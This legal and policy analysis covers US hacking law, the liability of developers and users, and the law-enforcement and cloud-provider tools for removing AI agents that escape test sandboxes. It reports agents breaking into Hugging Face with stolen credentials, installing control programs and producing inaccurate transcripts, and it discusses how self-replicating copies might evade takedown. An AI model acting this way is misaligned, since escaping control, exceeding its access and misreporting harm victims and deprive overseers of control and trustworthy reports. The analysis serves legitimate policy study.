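The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* recounts how a Georgia police sergeant searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not violated the CFAA. Justice Amy Coney Barrett described the test as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", as quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*. Someone either can or cannot access a system, or a particular area within it, and a bad motive does not make permitted access a violation. The Court did not decide whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, count as gates, or whether contracts and policies can too.

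The agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials and software flaws to get past access controls, so their access was unauthorised on any reading. The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to Philadelphia police is different because the agent used a form open to the public. Anthropic's permissions for its agent are irrelevant here because Anthropic had no power to grant or withhold access to a police website.

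The term "protected computer" includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication. The Supreme Court noted in *Van Buren* that (a)(2) therefore covers at least all information on every computer that connects to the internet. The definition also includes foreign computers whose use affects US commerce or communication, so a breakout onto a server in Finland could violate the CFAA.

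"Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Copying Hugging Face's private code left the originals in place, so it is hard to call damage, though it does count as obtaining information under (a)(2). The control programs that the agents installed on the company's servers are a better example of damage. "Loss" means a victim's reasonable costs, including the cost of investigating the intrusion and restoring systems, and Hugging Face must have had many such costs. The breach therefore seems to satisfy every part of (a)(2) except a person's intent.

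### Four people a prosecutor might consider

| Person | Intended unauthorised access? | Intended damage? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer whose agent breaks out of a test | No | No | No offence |
| Developer who knew of earlier breakouts and ran the test again | Disputed | No | Probably no offence |
| User who gave a lawful instruction | No | No | No offence |
| User who released an agent to cause harm | Yes | Yes | Offence |

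A developer running a hacking test intends its agent to break into a system the developer has permission to attack. Prosecutors can sometimes transfer a defendant's intent from one victim to another, so someone who shoots at one person and kills a bystander can still be guilty of murder. That argument would not work here because intending to attack your own test server is not a crime, so there is no criminal intent to transfer. When Anthropic's agent broke into a real company with the same name as a fictional target, the mistake was probably enough to defeat a charge.

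The case against a developer is stronger if the developer repeats a test after a breakout. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in cybersecurity and AI, told Johnson that only the first company to have a breakout could claim not to have known it was possible. He thinks later companies act at least knowingly. His argument fits some of the facts about OpenAI, which restarted its hacking tests in July after an earlier breakout.

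However, knowing that something could happen is different from intending it. Lawyers normally say that a person knew a result would happen only if the person was practically certain of it, and even that might not satisfy a statute that requires intention. OpenAI had rebuilt the compromised server and blocked the escape routes it knew about, which suggests it expected its repairs to work. Prosecutors would also need to show that people at OpenAI expected agents to enter other organisations' computers, since reaching the internet is not unauthorised access on its own.

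A developer would be in a much worse legal position if its staff watched an agent attack an outside company and chose to leave it running. From then on, supplying the agent with computing power would look like choosing to continue the intrusion. No public account describes anyone doing this. OpenAI took five and a half hours to start stopping its agents on July 19, but the known attack at that time was on its own research systems.

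An ordinary user is safer legally. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to collect suppliers' prices, and the agent finds a password and logs in to a supplier's private database. The owner wanted the prices but did not intend a break-in. The owner would lose that defence if they found out and told the agent to carry on.

It would also be weaker if the website's owner had already told the agent's operator to stay out. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser agent that shops for customers. In March 2026, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction, finding that the agent probably entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court then put the order on hold. Perplexity plainly meant its agent to use Amazon, so the dispute is about whose permission counts.

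A user who releases an agent to cause harm can be convicted even without choosing each victim. In 1988, graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released a self-replicating program that spread much faster than he had planned and disabled thousands of computers. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction under an earlier version of the CFAA in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the harm. Unlike Morris's program, an AI agent can choose its own methods, but this should not help someone who sent it to break into computers. Another federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 2(b), punishes anyone who wilfully causes another to do something that would be a crime if they did it themselves.

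The law still has a gap for replication without a break-in. Someone could tell an open-weight agent to keep renting servers and copying itself onto them. As long as it paid honestly and stayed on servers it had rented, its access would be authorised, and none of the four offences would apply. By contrast, a victim that broke into another company's server to delete a copy of the agent would intend the access, so the CFAA prohibits that response more clearly than it prohibits the agent's own intrusion. The statute exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies but has no equivalent exemption for private companies.

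### Why the AI cannot be the defendant

The CFAA defines a "person" as an individual, a firm, a corporation, a government body or a "legal or other entity". A prosecutor might argue that an AI agent is an "other entity", but a court would be unlikely to accept this, because US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons. Federal appeals courts have refused to treat an AI as an inventor under patent law or as an author under copyright law. An AI also has no money to pay a fine, it is unclear what imprisoning one would mean, and switching it off does not require a conviction.

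O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons. They argue that developers should design agents for high-stakes uses to obey a broad set of laws, including core criminal law, and to refuse illegal instructions. Legal duties would give courts a standard for judging an agent's conduct, but someone else would still have to pay for a violation.

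Prosecutors who want to charge the company instead of the AI face a problem, because an employer or accomplice is usually liable for a crime that someone else committed. If the AI cannot commit a crime, there may be none to attribute to the company.

### Can the agent's acts be attributed to the company?

Under federal law, a corporation is guilty of a crime if an employee or other agent commits it within the scope of their work and at least partly to benefit the company. The company's leaders do not have to order it or know about it. This is why Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that OpenAI's position would look very different if its agents were human. He said that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in the reports on the Hugging Face breach, they would read "like a criminal indictment" with a confession included.

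That argument depends entirely on the replacement. An employee has intentions that the law can attribute to the employer. An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, because the law of agency covers people and organisations and generally treats software as a tool. A company is responsible for how it uses a tool, but prosecutors have to show that a human being had the intention. Ohm told the same hearing that standards of intent written for human perpetrators could limit the use of hacking laws, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

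Prosecutors could try to combine what different employees knew. Some courts have allowed this for crimes that require knowledge, and it could help prosecutors in OpenAI's case, because one team noticed the agents' internet access in May and other staff restarted the tests in July. But combining employees' knowledge does not establish an intention that none of them had.

Michael Zweiback, a former head of the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, sees more room for a case. He told the Associated Press, in an article republished by the Los Angeles Times, that the Justice Department has statutes it can use if a company was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If an escaped agent did substantial damage, he said, the department would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. There is some evidence that OpenAI was reckless, since its responders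 saw the agents' message board in June and let the test continue. Senator Josh Hawley called decisions by the company's leadership "reckless" (Kapko 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Zweiback did not say which statute he would use. Under the CFAA, evidence of recklessness would help prove a violation of (a)(5)(B) only after prosecutors had shown intentional access.

Other former Justice Department officials doubt that prosecutors could make that case. Kiran Raj said it would be "a pretty big stretch" to claim that the companies were trying to break into anyone's systems, and he expects it to be hard to attribute an agent's own intentions to the companies. Leonard Bailey, former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for these incidents under the present statute. Raj and Bailey have the better reading of the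 current CFAA.

Prosecutors could also argue wilful blindness, which prevents people from escaping liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. The Supreme Court explained in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. This could apply to an engineer who strongly suspects that a test's target is a real company and deliberately avoids checking. It would not cover an engineer who sees a warning and misunderstands it, which is how OpenAI explains its failure to stop the tests in June. Wilful blindness substitutes only for knowledge, so a prosecutor would still need evidence that the engineer meant to access the target.

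### Could the victim sue under the CFAA?

Section 1030(g) allows anyone who suffers damage or loss because of a CFAA violation to sue the violator for compensation or an injunction. The plaintiff only has to show that a violation is more likely than not, whereas a prosecutor has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. But the plaintiff still has to prove the same intention, because the suit requires a violation.

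The incident must also involve one of the listed harms, other than damage to ten or more computers. The malicious package that Anthropic's agent uploaded ran on 15 systems, but even if it damaged all of them, their owners would need another listed harm to sue, such as $5,000 of loss. Hugging Face could probably reach that amount easily, but if that loss were its only listed harm, it could recover only economic damages. A victim has two years to sue, from either the act or the discovery of the damage.

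Section 1030(g) of the CFAA bars claims for negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware, which rules out the most natural complaint against a developer, that it built a bad sandbox. The victim could still sue under state law for negligence or product liability, which usually do not require intent. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Ohm mentioned both as possible ways to hold AI companies accountable.

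### Lawsuits and investigations so far

As far as is publicly known, no prosecutor has charged a developer over the 2026 breakouts. The legal action has been civil, and most of it relies on state law.

On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's hacking law, Penal Code section 502. The law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accessed "or cause[d] to be accessed" a computer system, as quoted from the complaint in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Section 502's requirements should be easier to meet than the CFAA's, because "knowingly" is a lower standard than "intentionally" and causing access is enough. The section also creates criminal offences, so a California prosecutor could try the same theory.

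LASST also cites a California law, in force since January 2026, that prevents a developer or user of AI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore could not use that defence, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. The law also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", which is awkward for LASST because it says that, to its knowledge, no autonomous agent has hacked it.

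LASST claims a right to sue under California's unfair competition law, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). To use that law, private plaintiffs normally have to show they lost money or property, so the court might dismiss the case without deciding whether OpenAI broke the hacking law. LASST's founder said he went ahead with the suit because Hugging Face had indicated it would not sue and had since agreed to be bought by Nvidia. The group wants an order stopping OpenAI's agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

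California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has a clearer right to sue and does not have to prove a federal hacking crime to win. On November 16 he sued OpenAI, alleging that it created a public nuisance and broke the unfair competition law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. The higher figure counts losses of control, not successful break-ins, and no court has tested the allegations. Bonta wants an injunction, an order to end the alleged nuisance, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities he is suing.

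Bonta's complaint also describes an agent that escaped during training on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened. If true, this is evidence a prosecutor would want, because it concerns what the company did after learning of an escape. But using a public chatbot might not be unauthorised access, so a CFAA case over the episode could still fail.

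The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that a company intended its agents to hack anyone. On October 14 it sent civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face breach, according to Egypt Independent's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

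### Whom the FBI and Justice Department want to prosecute

FBI Director Kash Patel called autonomous attacks "the new frontier" when Hawley questioned him at a congressional hearing in September. He said that, given its resources, the bureau needed to pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He did not want to punish people who lawfully create a model that a criminal later alters and distributes.

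Patel's answer covers the user who releases an agent to cause harm, and it offers some reassurance to developers of open-weight models. It does not directly address a developer whose own test goes wrong. Patel was describing the FBI's priorities, so his answer does not rule out investigating such a developer. Attorney General Todd Blanche spoke more broadly, saying that the department would investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law".

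On October 13, Blanche signed a memorandum creating the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, which the department announced on November 5. The task force organises the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, sorts out overlapping investigations, recommends enforcement priorities, and develops guidance on prosecuting AI-related conduct. It is also the department's main contact with Clayton's Super Intelligence Force. Blanche or two of his deputies chair it, and its members include representatives of the FBI and the department's criminal and national security divisions. It has absorbed an AI task force that the previous attorney general announced in January 2026.

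The memorandum's stated target is "misuse" by foreign states, international criminal organisations, and "individual or corporate actors engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct", as quoted by the National Law Review. These are all people or organisations using AI to do something wrong. A developer could fall within the last group if its own conduct broke the law, but the memorandum does not settle whether an accidental breakout would break the law. The task force's prosecution guidance, which will cover how to evaluate companies' compliance measures, could address that. Task force co-chair Stephen Weiss has said the department will press companies to maintain safeguards over how their systems behave.

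Prosecutors should notify the task force, if it asks, when they open an AI-related investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. The National Law Review warns that this tends to slow investigations. ExecutiveGov reports, however, that under the memorandum the task force should avoid delaying cases, and prosecutors may skip the notice in an emergency, such as an imminent threat to public safety or a risk of losing evidence. A spreading AI agent should qualify on both grounds. The task force coordinates legal cases, and its published duties don't include finding or stopping an agent.

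### Should recklessness be enough?

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill in October, the AI Agent Accountability Act, that would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. It would also apply parts of the CFAA to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to block such conduct.

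The bill would matter most for a developer that repeats a test after a breakout. Prosecutors could focus on what the company knew and how well it had secured the test, without proving that anyone wanted an intrusion. After the disclosures of 2026, a large developer would struggle to claim it had no reason to know that its agents can hack. The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so the bill could not make the July breach a crime.

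Ohm urged Congress to go further in the most serious cases and consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. A developer would then have a reason to prevent harm even if nobody could later prove what its staff knew.

Bailey is not sure that rewriting the CFAA would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. There is also a good case for reserving prison for people who meant to do wrong. If having reason to know is enough for a conviction, engineers may avoid writing down their concerns. Civil liability carries some of the same risk, but it can make the company pay for a victim's losses without a prosecutor having to prove what any engineer intended.

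## How the FBI could disable copies on other people's machines

The FBI can delete malicious software from private computers without asking their owners if a judge issues a warrant. It has done this several times since 2021, and it does not have to arrest or charge anyone first. It could use the same power to delete copies of an AI model on hacked machines. But each warrant requires a suspected crime, and even a fairly quick operation in 2021 began more than five weeks after the hacking became public.

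### One warrant for many districts

A federal judge can normally authorise searches only in the judge's own district, and the country has 94 districts. This hindered investigations of botnets, which are networks of infected computers that hackers control remotely. *Disrupting Botnets* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) explains that the Justice Department asked for a rule change in 2013 because a large botnet might have machines in every district, and nobody could coordinate 94 warrants at once. The change took effect in 2016 as Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure.

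The rule lets one magistrate judge authorise remote searches across the country, along with the seizure or copying of data, under three conditions:

- Investigators are looking into a violation of section 1030(a)(5), the part of the CFAA that covers damage to computers.
- The computers to be searched have suffered damage without authorisation.
- Those computers are in five or more districts.

Investigators must also show probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime or property used to commit one. The computers' owners do not have to be suspects. In the Justice Department's December 2023 *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, an FBI agent relied on a 1978 Supreme Court decision that allows searches of innocent people's property if evidence is likely to be there.

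The FBI usually has 14 days to carry out the warrant. A judge can let the FBI act at any hour and wait to tell the owners, generally for up to 30 days. After that, the FBI must make reasonable efforts to notify them, which it has done by email, through internet providers and on its website.

The CFAA's exemption for law enforcement, section 1030(f), covers only "lawfully authorized" activity, so the FBI still needs a warrant, the owner's consent or some other legal basis.

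### How the FBI has removed malware

In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, software that many organisations use to run their own email servers. They left web shells, small scripts that let them return and control a server. Microsoft disclosed the attacks on March 2, and many owners cleaned their servers, but hundreds of web shells remained at the end of the month. The FBI asked for a warrant that would start on about April 9. It planned to enter each web shell with its password, copy it as evidence and send a command that would make the server delete it, according to the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021).

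The KV botnet consisted of hundreds of old routers in US homes and small offices. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese government, used them to disguise attacks on critical infrastructure. In December 2023 the FBI used the botnet's own communication system to delete the malware from the routers. The FBI also blocked the routers' connections to the machines that controlled the botnet, although the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* notes that restarting a router undoes this protection.

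PlugX is malware that gave Chinese state-backed hackers control of Windows computers. French police had gained access to a server that could send one version of PlugX a command to delete itself. The FBI worked with them to send that command to infected computers in the United States under nine successive warrants, from August 2024 to January 2025. The operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks, according to the Justice Department.

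On April 7, 2026, the Justice Department announced a similar operation against Russian military intelligence. The hackers had changed the settings on TP-Link routers so that some people trying to reach real websites went to fake copies, where the hackers could steal their passwords. The FBI collected evidence from the routers, reset the settings and closed off the hackers' way in.

| Operation | US machines | Time from discovery to action | What the FBI removed | What stayed vulnerable |
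|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange web shells (2021) | Hundreds | 38 days from Microsoft's announcement | Web shells, after copying them | Unpatched software, and any other malware on the network |
| KV botnet (December 2023, announced 2024) | Hundreds | Over 6 months from the first public reports on Volt Typhoon | The botnet malware | Obsolete routers that no longer get security updates |
| PlugX (2024–25) | About 4,258 | Unclear for this version, but the FBI had seen PlugX since at least 2012 | PlugX and the files that restarted it | Computers that never received the command |
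| TP-Link routers (2026) | Unclear, in more than 23 states | Unclear, but the hacking began by 2024 | Malicious settings | Old or outdated routers, until owners replaced or updated them |

In all four cases, the FBI could send a command that the malware or the device would obey. An AI agent that runs its own copy of a model on a victim's machine might not accept outside commands. To remove it, the FBI might have to log in with a stolen password that the agent had used, or exploit the flaw that had let the agent in, if the agent had not fixed it. The committee that drafted Rule 41(b)(6)(B) expected investigators to install software on victims' computers if necessary, so the rule itself probably allows this.

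The bigger worry is that the FBI's command could break something else on the machine. Before the Exchange operation, the FBI tested its command on its own server and briefed an outside expert on the code. Before the KV operation, it tested its commands on every type of Cisco and NetGear router it had found in the botnet. An AI agent, however, could be running on servers that are each set up differently, including one that a hospital needs for its patients.

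Whoever controls the software may also resist. During a 2024 operation against a botnet of more than 200,000 devices worldwide, somebody tried and failed to stop the FBI by flooding its servers with traffic, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*. An AI agent might instead notice that other copies were disappearing and move to another machine before the FBI reached it.

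### Seizing servers and domains

The Justice Department can sometimes disable malware without entering every infected computer, by seizing the servers that send out instructions or the domain names that infected computers use to find those servers. In 2018 it used forfeiture law to seize a domain that hackers were using to command a botnet. It can also bring a civil forfeiture case against the property itself, which requires a connection to a crime but not a conviction.

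Cutting an agent's control program off from its model would have suited the Hugging Face breach, where the models were at OpenAI and the control programs would have had nothing to direct them. It would do much less against an agent that has copied its model to the victim's machine and can keep running without outside contact.

Computers infected by the Kelihos botnet passed instructions to one another instead of relying on a central server. The FBI fed them new routing information until they would communicate only with a server it controlled. This method might work against AI copies that coordinate with each other, but it wouldn't affect copies that never communicate.

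### Civil injunctions

Under 18 U.S.C. 1345, the Justice Department can ask a court for a civil order to stop certain kinds of fraud that are under way or about to happen. A similar law, 18 U.S.C. 2521, covers illegal interception of communications. In 2011 the department used a restraining order against Coreflood, a botnet of hundreds of thousands of computers. The department said identified owners could opt out if they wanted to keep Coreflood running. In 2014 the department used both laws to make domain registries block the addresses that controlled the GameOver Zeus botnet and redirect its traffic to a substitute server.

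An injunction is poorly suited to stopping an escaped test agent. The Justice Department warned in 2015 that courts may lack the power to act against a botnet whose activities are neither fraud nor illegal wiretapping. Bills introduced in Congress in 2021 and 2022 would have extended section 1345 to hacking that damages at least 100 computers in a year. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Recommendation 4.5.3* (2022) proposes a similar change, which would help against human hackers. But its text still begins with "If a person is", so a court would need to find a person who was breaking the law or about to do so. The change would therefore do little about an agent that nobody told to attack.

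### If no person committed a crime

The Rule 41 warrant has the same weakness, because the rule requires an investigation of a violation of section 1030(a)(5), and a break-in that no person intended is probably not a violation. The rule also requires that the computer has been damaged. An AI agent that breaks into a server and installs a copy of itself has probably damaged the server in the legal sense. In the KV case, the FBI argued that installing unauthorised malware impaired a router's integrity, and the same reasoning should apply to an unauthorised model.

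Early in an incident, this may not matter, because investigators do not have to name a suspect. A judge could reasonably have found probable cause when Hugging Face reported an unknown intruder, but that would have been much harder once OpenAI had identified the agents as its own. An FBI agent who knew this could not honestly leave it out of an affidavit. An existing warrant could also be challenged if the FBI kept using it after learning that there was probably no crime. The FBI could therefore lose its best tool for deleting the copies once it learned what they were.

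Prosecutors might still have a case for a warrant if they had evidence that somebody had released the agent deliberately, hijacked it or knowingly let its attack continue. Showing only that somebody might have done so would not be enough.

In an emergency, the FBI might not need a warrant. The Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, lets officials act immediately when lives are in danger, whether or not there has been a crime. Firefighters, for example, do not need a warrant to enter a burning building. An AI agent interfering with hospital equipment might justify entering a computer without a warrant, but an idle copy on a university server probably would not. No court appears to have approved the mass deletion of software on this basis.

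Congress could fix the problem by allowing a warrant to remove software that has damaged computers without authorisation, whether or not anyone intended the damage. The Constitution would probably permit this, because since 1967 the Supreme Court has accepted warrants for housing inspections that don't require evidence of a crime. The main objection is that the government would gain a new way into the computers of people who have done nothing wrong. Limiting the warrant to one identified program and requiring prompt notice to owners would partly address this objection.

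Even a new warrant of this kind would not cover every copy, because an agent that rents a server normally has not damaged it. The simplest way to disable a copy on a rented server is to have the provider turn the server off.

### Describing software that changes or moves

The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe specifically what investigators will search and seize. The Exchange warrant did this by listing the web shells' file locations. Such a list would quickly go out of date if an AI agent kept moving.

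The PlugX warrants offer a better model because they described how to recognise infected computers. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* defined the targets as US computers with a version of PlugX that contacted a particular server and answered a command from it. The FBI did not have to know in advance which computers those would be. A similar warrant for an AI agent could cover machines that fit the description even if the agent reached them up to 14 days after the judge signed it.

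The description would be hard to write. Investigators can identify an exact copy of a model's weights by its hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file. But even a small change to the weights produces a different hash, and an agent could easily make such a change. The hash could also match too many computers. If the model were an open-weight one such as Qwen, many people would have the same file for lawful reasons.

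A better description would combine the model with signs of the break-in, such as the stolen account that installed it or the address it contacts. If the agent changed all of those, investigators would have to go back to the judge.

### What to delete and what to keep

Past warrants let the FBI only delete particular malware and change particular settings, not copy the owner's other files. An equivalent warrant for an AI agent would let the FBI stop the running program, delete the weights and the software that connects the model to its tools, and remove anything that would restart the program.

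Immediately deleting everything the agent put on a machine could destroy the evidence needed to find the other copies. The agent's logs may show which machines it attacked next and which passwords it used. They may also contain private information from the victim's files, so the warrant would need to limit what the FBI could copy and who could read it. Investigators would also want network records, since METR found that some of the OpenAI agents' transcripts were inaccurate.

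The weights of a model with 27 billion parameters take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and those of the largest models take up far more. Copying the weights from hundreds of machines would be slow and mostly pointless, so the FBI could keep one full copy of each version and record the hashes of the rest. If the weights were a developer's secret, the FBI would also have to guard its copies against theft.

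If investigators have no time to copy anything, they could disconnect the machine from the network and leave its files in place. This would preserve evidence and stop the agent from spreading, but it would disrupt the owner's work.

### Copies on foreign machines

Rule 41(b)(6)(B) refers to US judicial districts, and the FBI limited its warrants in these operations to computers in the United States. For computers elsewhere, it has relied on foreign police. In 2021, police abroad replaced a file on a server that controlled the Emotet botnet. Infected computers around the world downloaded the new file as a routine update, which cut them off from the hackers. FBI agent Blair Newman explained in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021) that the bureau sought a warrant for the US computers "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court decided that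 the bureau was acting jointly with the foreign police.

This works when the other country is friendly and ready to act. Only one of the four machines in Palisade's demonstration was in the United States, so the FBI would have needed help from three other governments. The chain also would not have met the five-district requirement, but a judge in the US machine's district could have issued an ordinary warrant if there was evidence of a crime.

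### Can the FBI act fast enough?

The 38 days before the Exchange operation were about 340 times as long as the 2 hours and 41 minutes that Palisade's agent needed to make three copies. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the FBI, which spent part of March 2021 working with CISA to warn owners so they could clean their own servers. The FBI also had no reason to think the web shells would copy themselves to new machines in the meantime.

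In an emergency, a judge could approve a warrant within hours. Agents can swear to the affidavit by telephone, as FBI agents did in the KV and PlugX cases. Finding the copies and making sure that a command will remove them safely would take longer.

Reaching every machine also takes time. A computer had to be switched on and contact the right server to receive the new Emotet file, so in more than three weeks the file reached only about 2,000 of the more than 45,000 US computers that appeared to be infected. Partial success is still useful against an ordinary botnet, but a self-replicating agent could start spreading again from one surviving copy.

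If a machine's owner consents, the FBI can act faster because it needs neither a warrant nor a suspected crime. It could therefore act even if no person intended the intrusion. Consent would work best with a university or company that has technical staff on call, and worst with hundreds of small businesses that do not know they have been hacked. The FBI could ask the owners it can reach while prosecutors prepare a warrant for the rest. Before an incident, it could also test removal commands on common types of AI server and draft a warrant application.

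## What cloud providers can shut down and what government can compel

A cloud provider can turn off a rented machine without a warrant, whether or not anyone has committed a crime. If an escaped AI system is running in a US data centre, the provider may be the first body able to stop it. The government has no clear power to order a provider to turn off the machine. In June 2026, the Commerce Department did get an AI model taken offline worldwide within hours, but it used export control law, which would be poorly suited to stopping a runaway agent.

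### Suspending, isolating and preserving

Cloud providers' contracts give them broad powers to suspend customers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest provider, can suspend a customer immediately under its standard agreement if it decides the customer's use threatens its services or anyone else's security, could expose AWS to liability, or may be fraudulent. Google Cloud's terms usually give a customer 24 hours to correct a violation of its usage rules, but Google can act immediately if the activity could harm other customers or if it suspects an outsider has gained access to the account.

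An agent that attacks other computers from a rented server would clearly qualify for suspension. One that pays its bills and only copies itself is a harder case, but AWS could reasonably decide that it poses a security risk to others.

A provider can suspend the whole account, or it can act more narrowly by revoking the passwords and keys an agent is using, cutting one machine off from the network, or shutting that machine down. Revoking a key does not stop machines that are already running. When AWS finds a customer's key exposed on a public website, it can attach a quarantine policy that blocks risky actions such as starting new servers. An agent could then no longer use that key to rent more machines, but its existing copies would keep working.

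Turning a machine off erases its working memory, which may hold evidence such as the agent's latest instructions or the keys to encrypted files. It is usually better to disconnect the machine first, copy its disks and, if possible, its memory, and then turn it off. Under 18 U.S.C. 2703(f), a government agency can require a provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency asks again. The agency can do this without a court order, but it generally needs a court order or a subpoena to see the records.

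### What a provider can and cannot see

A provider knows who opened an account, how they pay, which machines they rent and roughly how much data those machines exchange with other addresses, but usually not what the machines are running. AWS says it designed its current servers so that its staff cannot log in to them or read a customer's memory. Banks and hospitals want that protection, but it also makes an escaped agent on a rented graphics processor look, to the provider, much like any other customer running a language model.

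The first sign of trouble may therefore be a victim's complaint. If the victim recorded the attacker's network address and the time of the attack, the provider can usually work out which customer was using that address. A new account that rents many graphics processors, or a server that starts probing thousands of other computers, might also attract the provider's attention.

Providers could search customers' machines more thoroughly. Google offers a security service that scans the memory of customers' virtual machines from the outside for cryptocurrency-mining programs. A similar scan might look for a particular model's weights, although these would mostly be in the graphics processor's memory rather than the machine's main memory. A match with an open-weight model would also prove little by itself.

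Stolen accounts make detection harder because the provider sees a valid login from an established customer. OpenAI's agents used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services as they tried to reach Hugging Face, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch*, an opinion piece from the Office of Rep. Lieu (August 2026). Suspending a stolen account also cuts off its rightful owner, who may be running a business on it.

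Speed is another problem. In November 2021, Google reported that attackers had used most of 50 recently compromised machines in its cloud to mine cryptocurrency. In more than half of the mining cases with a known timeline, the mining software was downloaded within 22 seconds of the break-in. Google concluded that a person could almost never intervene fast enough to prevent this, and those attackers were using ordinary scripts. A model's weights take longer to download than a mining program, but probably minutes rather than days.

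Many smaller companies also rent out graphics processors, and some websites let individuals rent out their spare ones. Other companies resell a large provider's machines, and the large provider may know only the reseller. None of these companies can suspend an account at another, so an agent that loses its machines at one could open an account elsewhere. A small provider may have nobody on duty at night to answer a call from the FBI.

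### What a provider may tell the government

The Stored Communications Act generally bars providers from giving customers' communications or account records to the government without a subpoena, warrant or court order. Section 2702 of title 18 has several exceptions that could apply to a runaway agent.

The most important exception covers emergencies. A provider may disclose both communications and account records to a government agency if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. An AI agent interfering with a hospital's equipment would meet that test, but damage to computers or loss of money is not enough. The exception does not require disclosure, so an FBI agent can explain why the situation is urgent, but the provider decides whether to hand anything over.

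A provider may also disclose what it must to protect its own rights or property. This applies more clearly to an agent that attacks the provider's systems or steals its computing power than to one that pays for a server and attacks somebody else. If the agent is using a stolen account, the simplest route is to get the rightful owner's consent, which allows the provider to share the account's contents and records. The 2015 information-sharing act, when it is in force, also lets providers share details such as the address an attack came from.

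Capturing an agent's traffic live would be more useful than old records because it could reveal where the other copies are. The Wiretap Act normally forbids this without a court order. One exception, in 18 U.S.C. 2511(2)(a)(i), lets a provider intercept communications when that is necessary to run its service or protect its rights or property. Another, in 2511(2)(i), lets investigators monitor a "computer trespasser" on a machine if the machine's owner or operator agrees and the investigators collect no one else's communications.

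The trespasser exception may not cover an AI intruder. The statute defines a computer trespasser as a "person" who accesses a computer without authorisation, and its definition of a person covers individuals, organisations and government employees, but not software. A court might decide that Congress plainly meant to let victims invite the FBI to watch any intruder, but a careful prosecutor would probably still want a court order. The exception also excludes anyone the operator knows to have a contract for access to the machine, so it would not cover an agent on a server rented in the normal way.

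### The proposed customer-identification rule

Rented servers would be easier to trace if providers had to check who their customers were. On January 29, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that would have required companies that rent out basic computing resources, such as processing and storage, to verify the identity of foreign customers. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the rule's duties would have extended to foreign resellers. The proposal also would have let Commerce bar or restrict service to foreign customers linked to malicious hacking.

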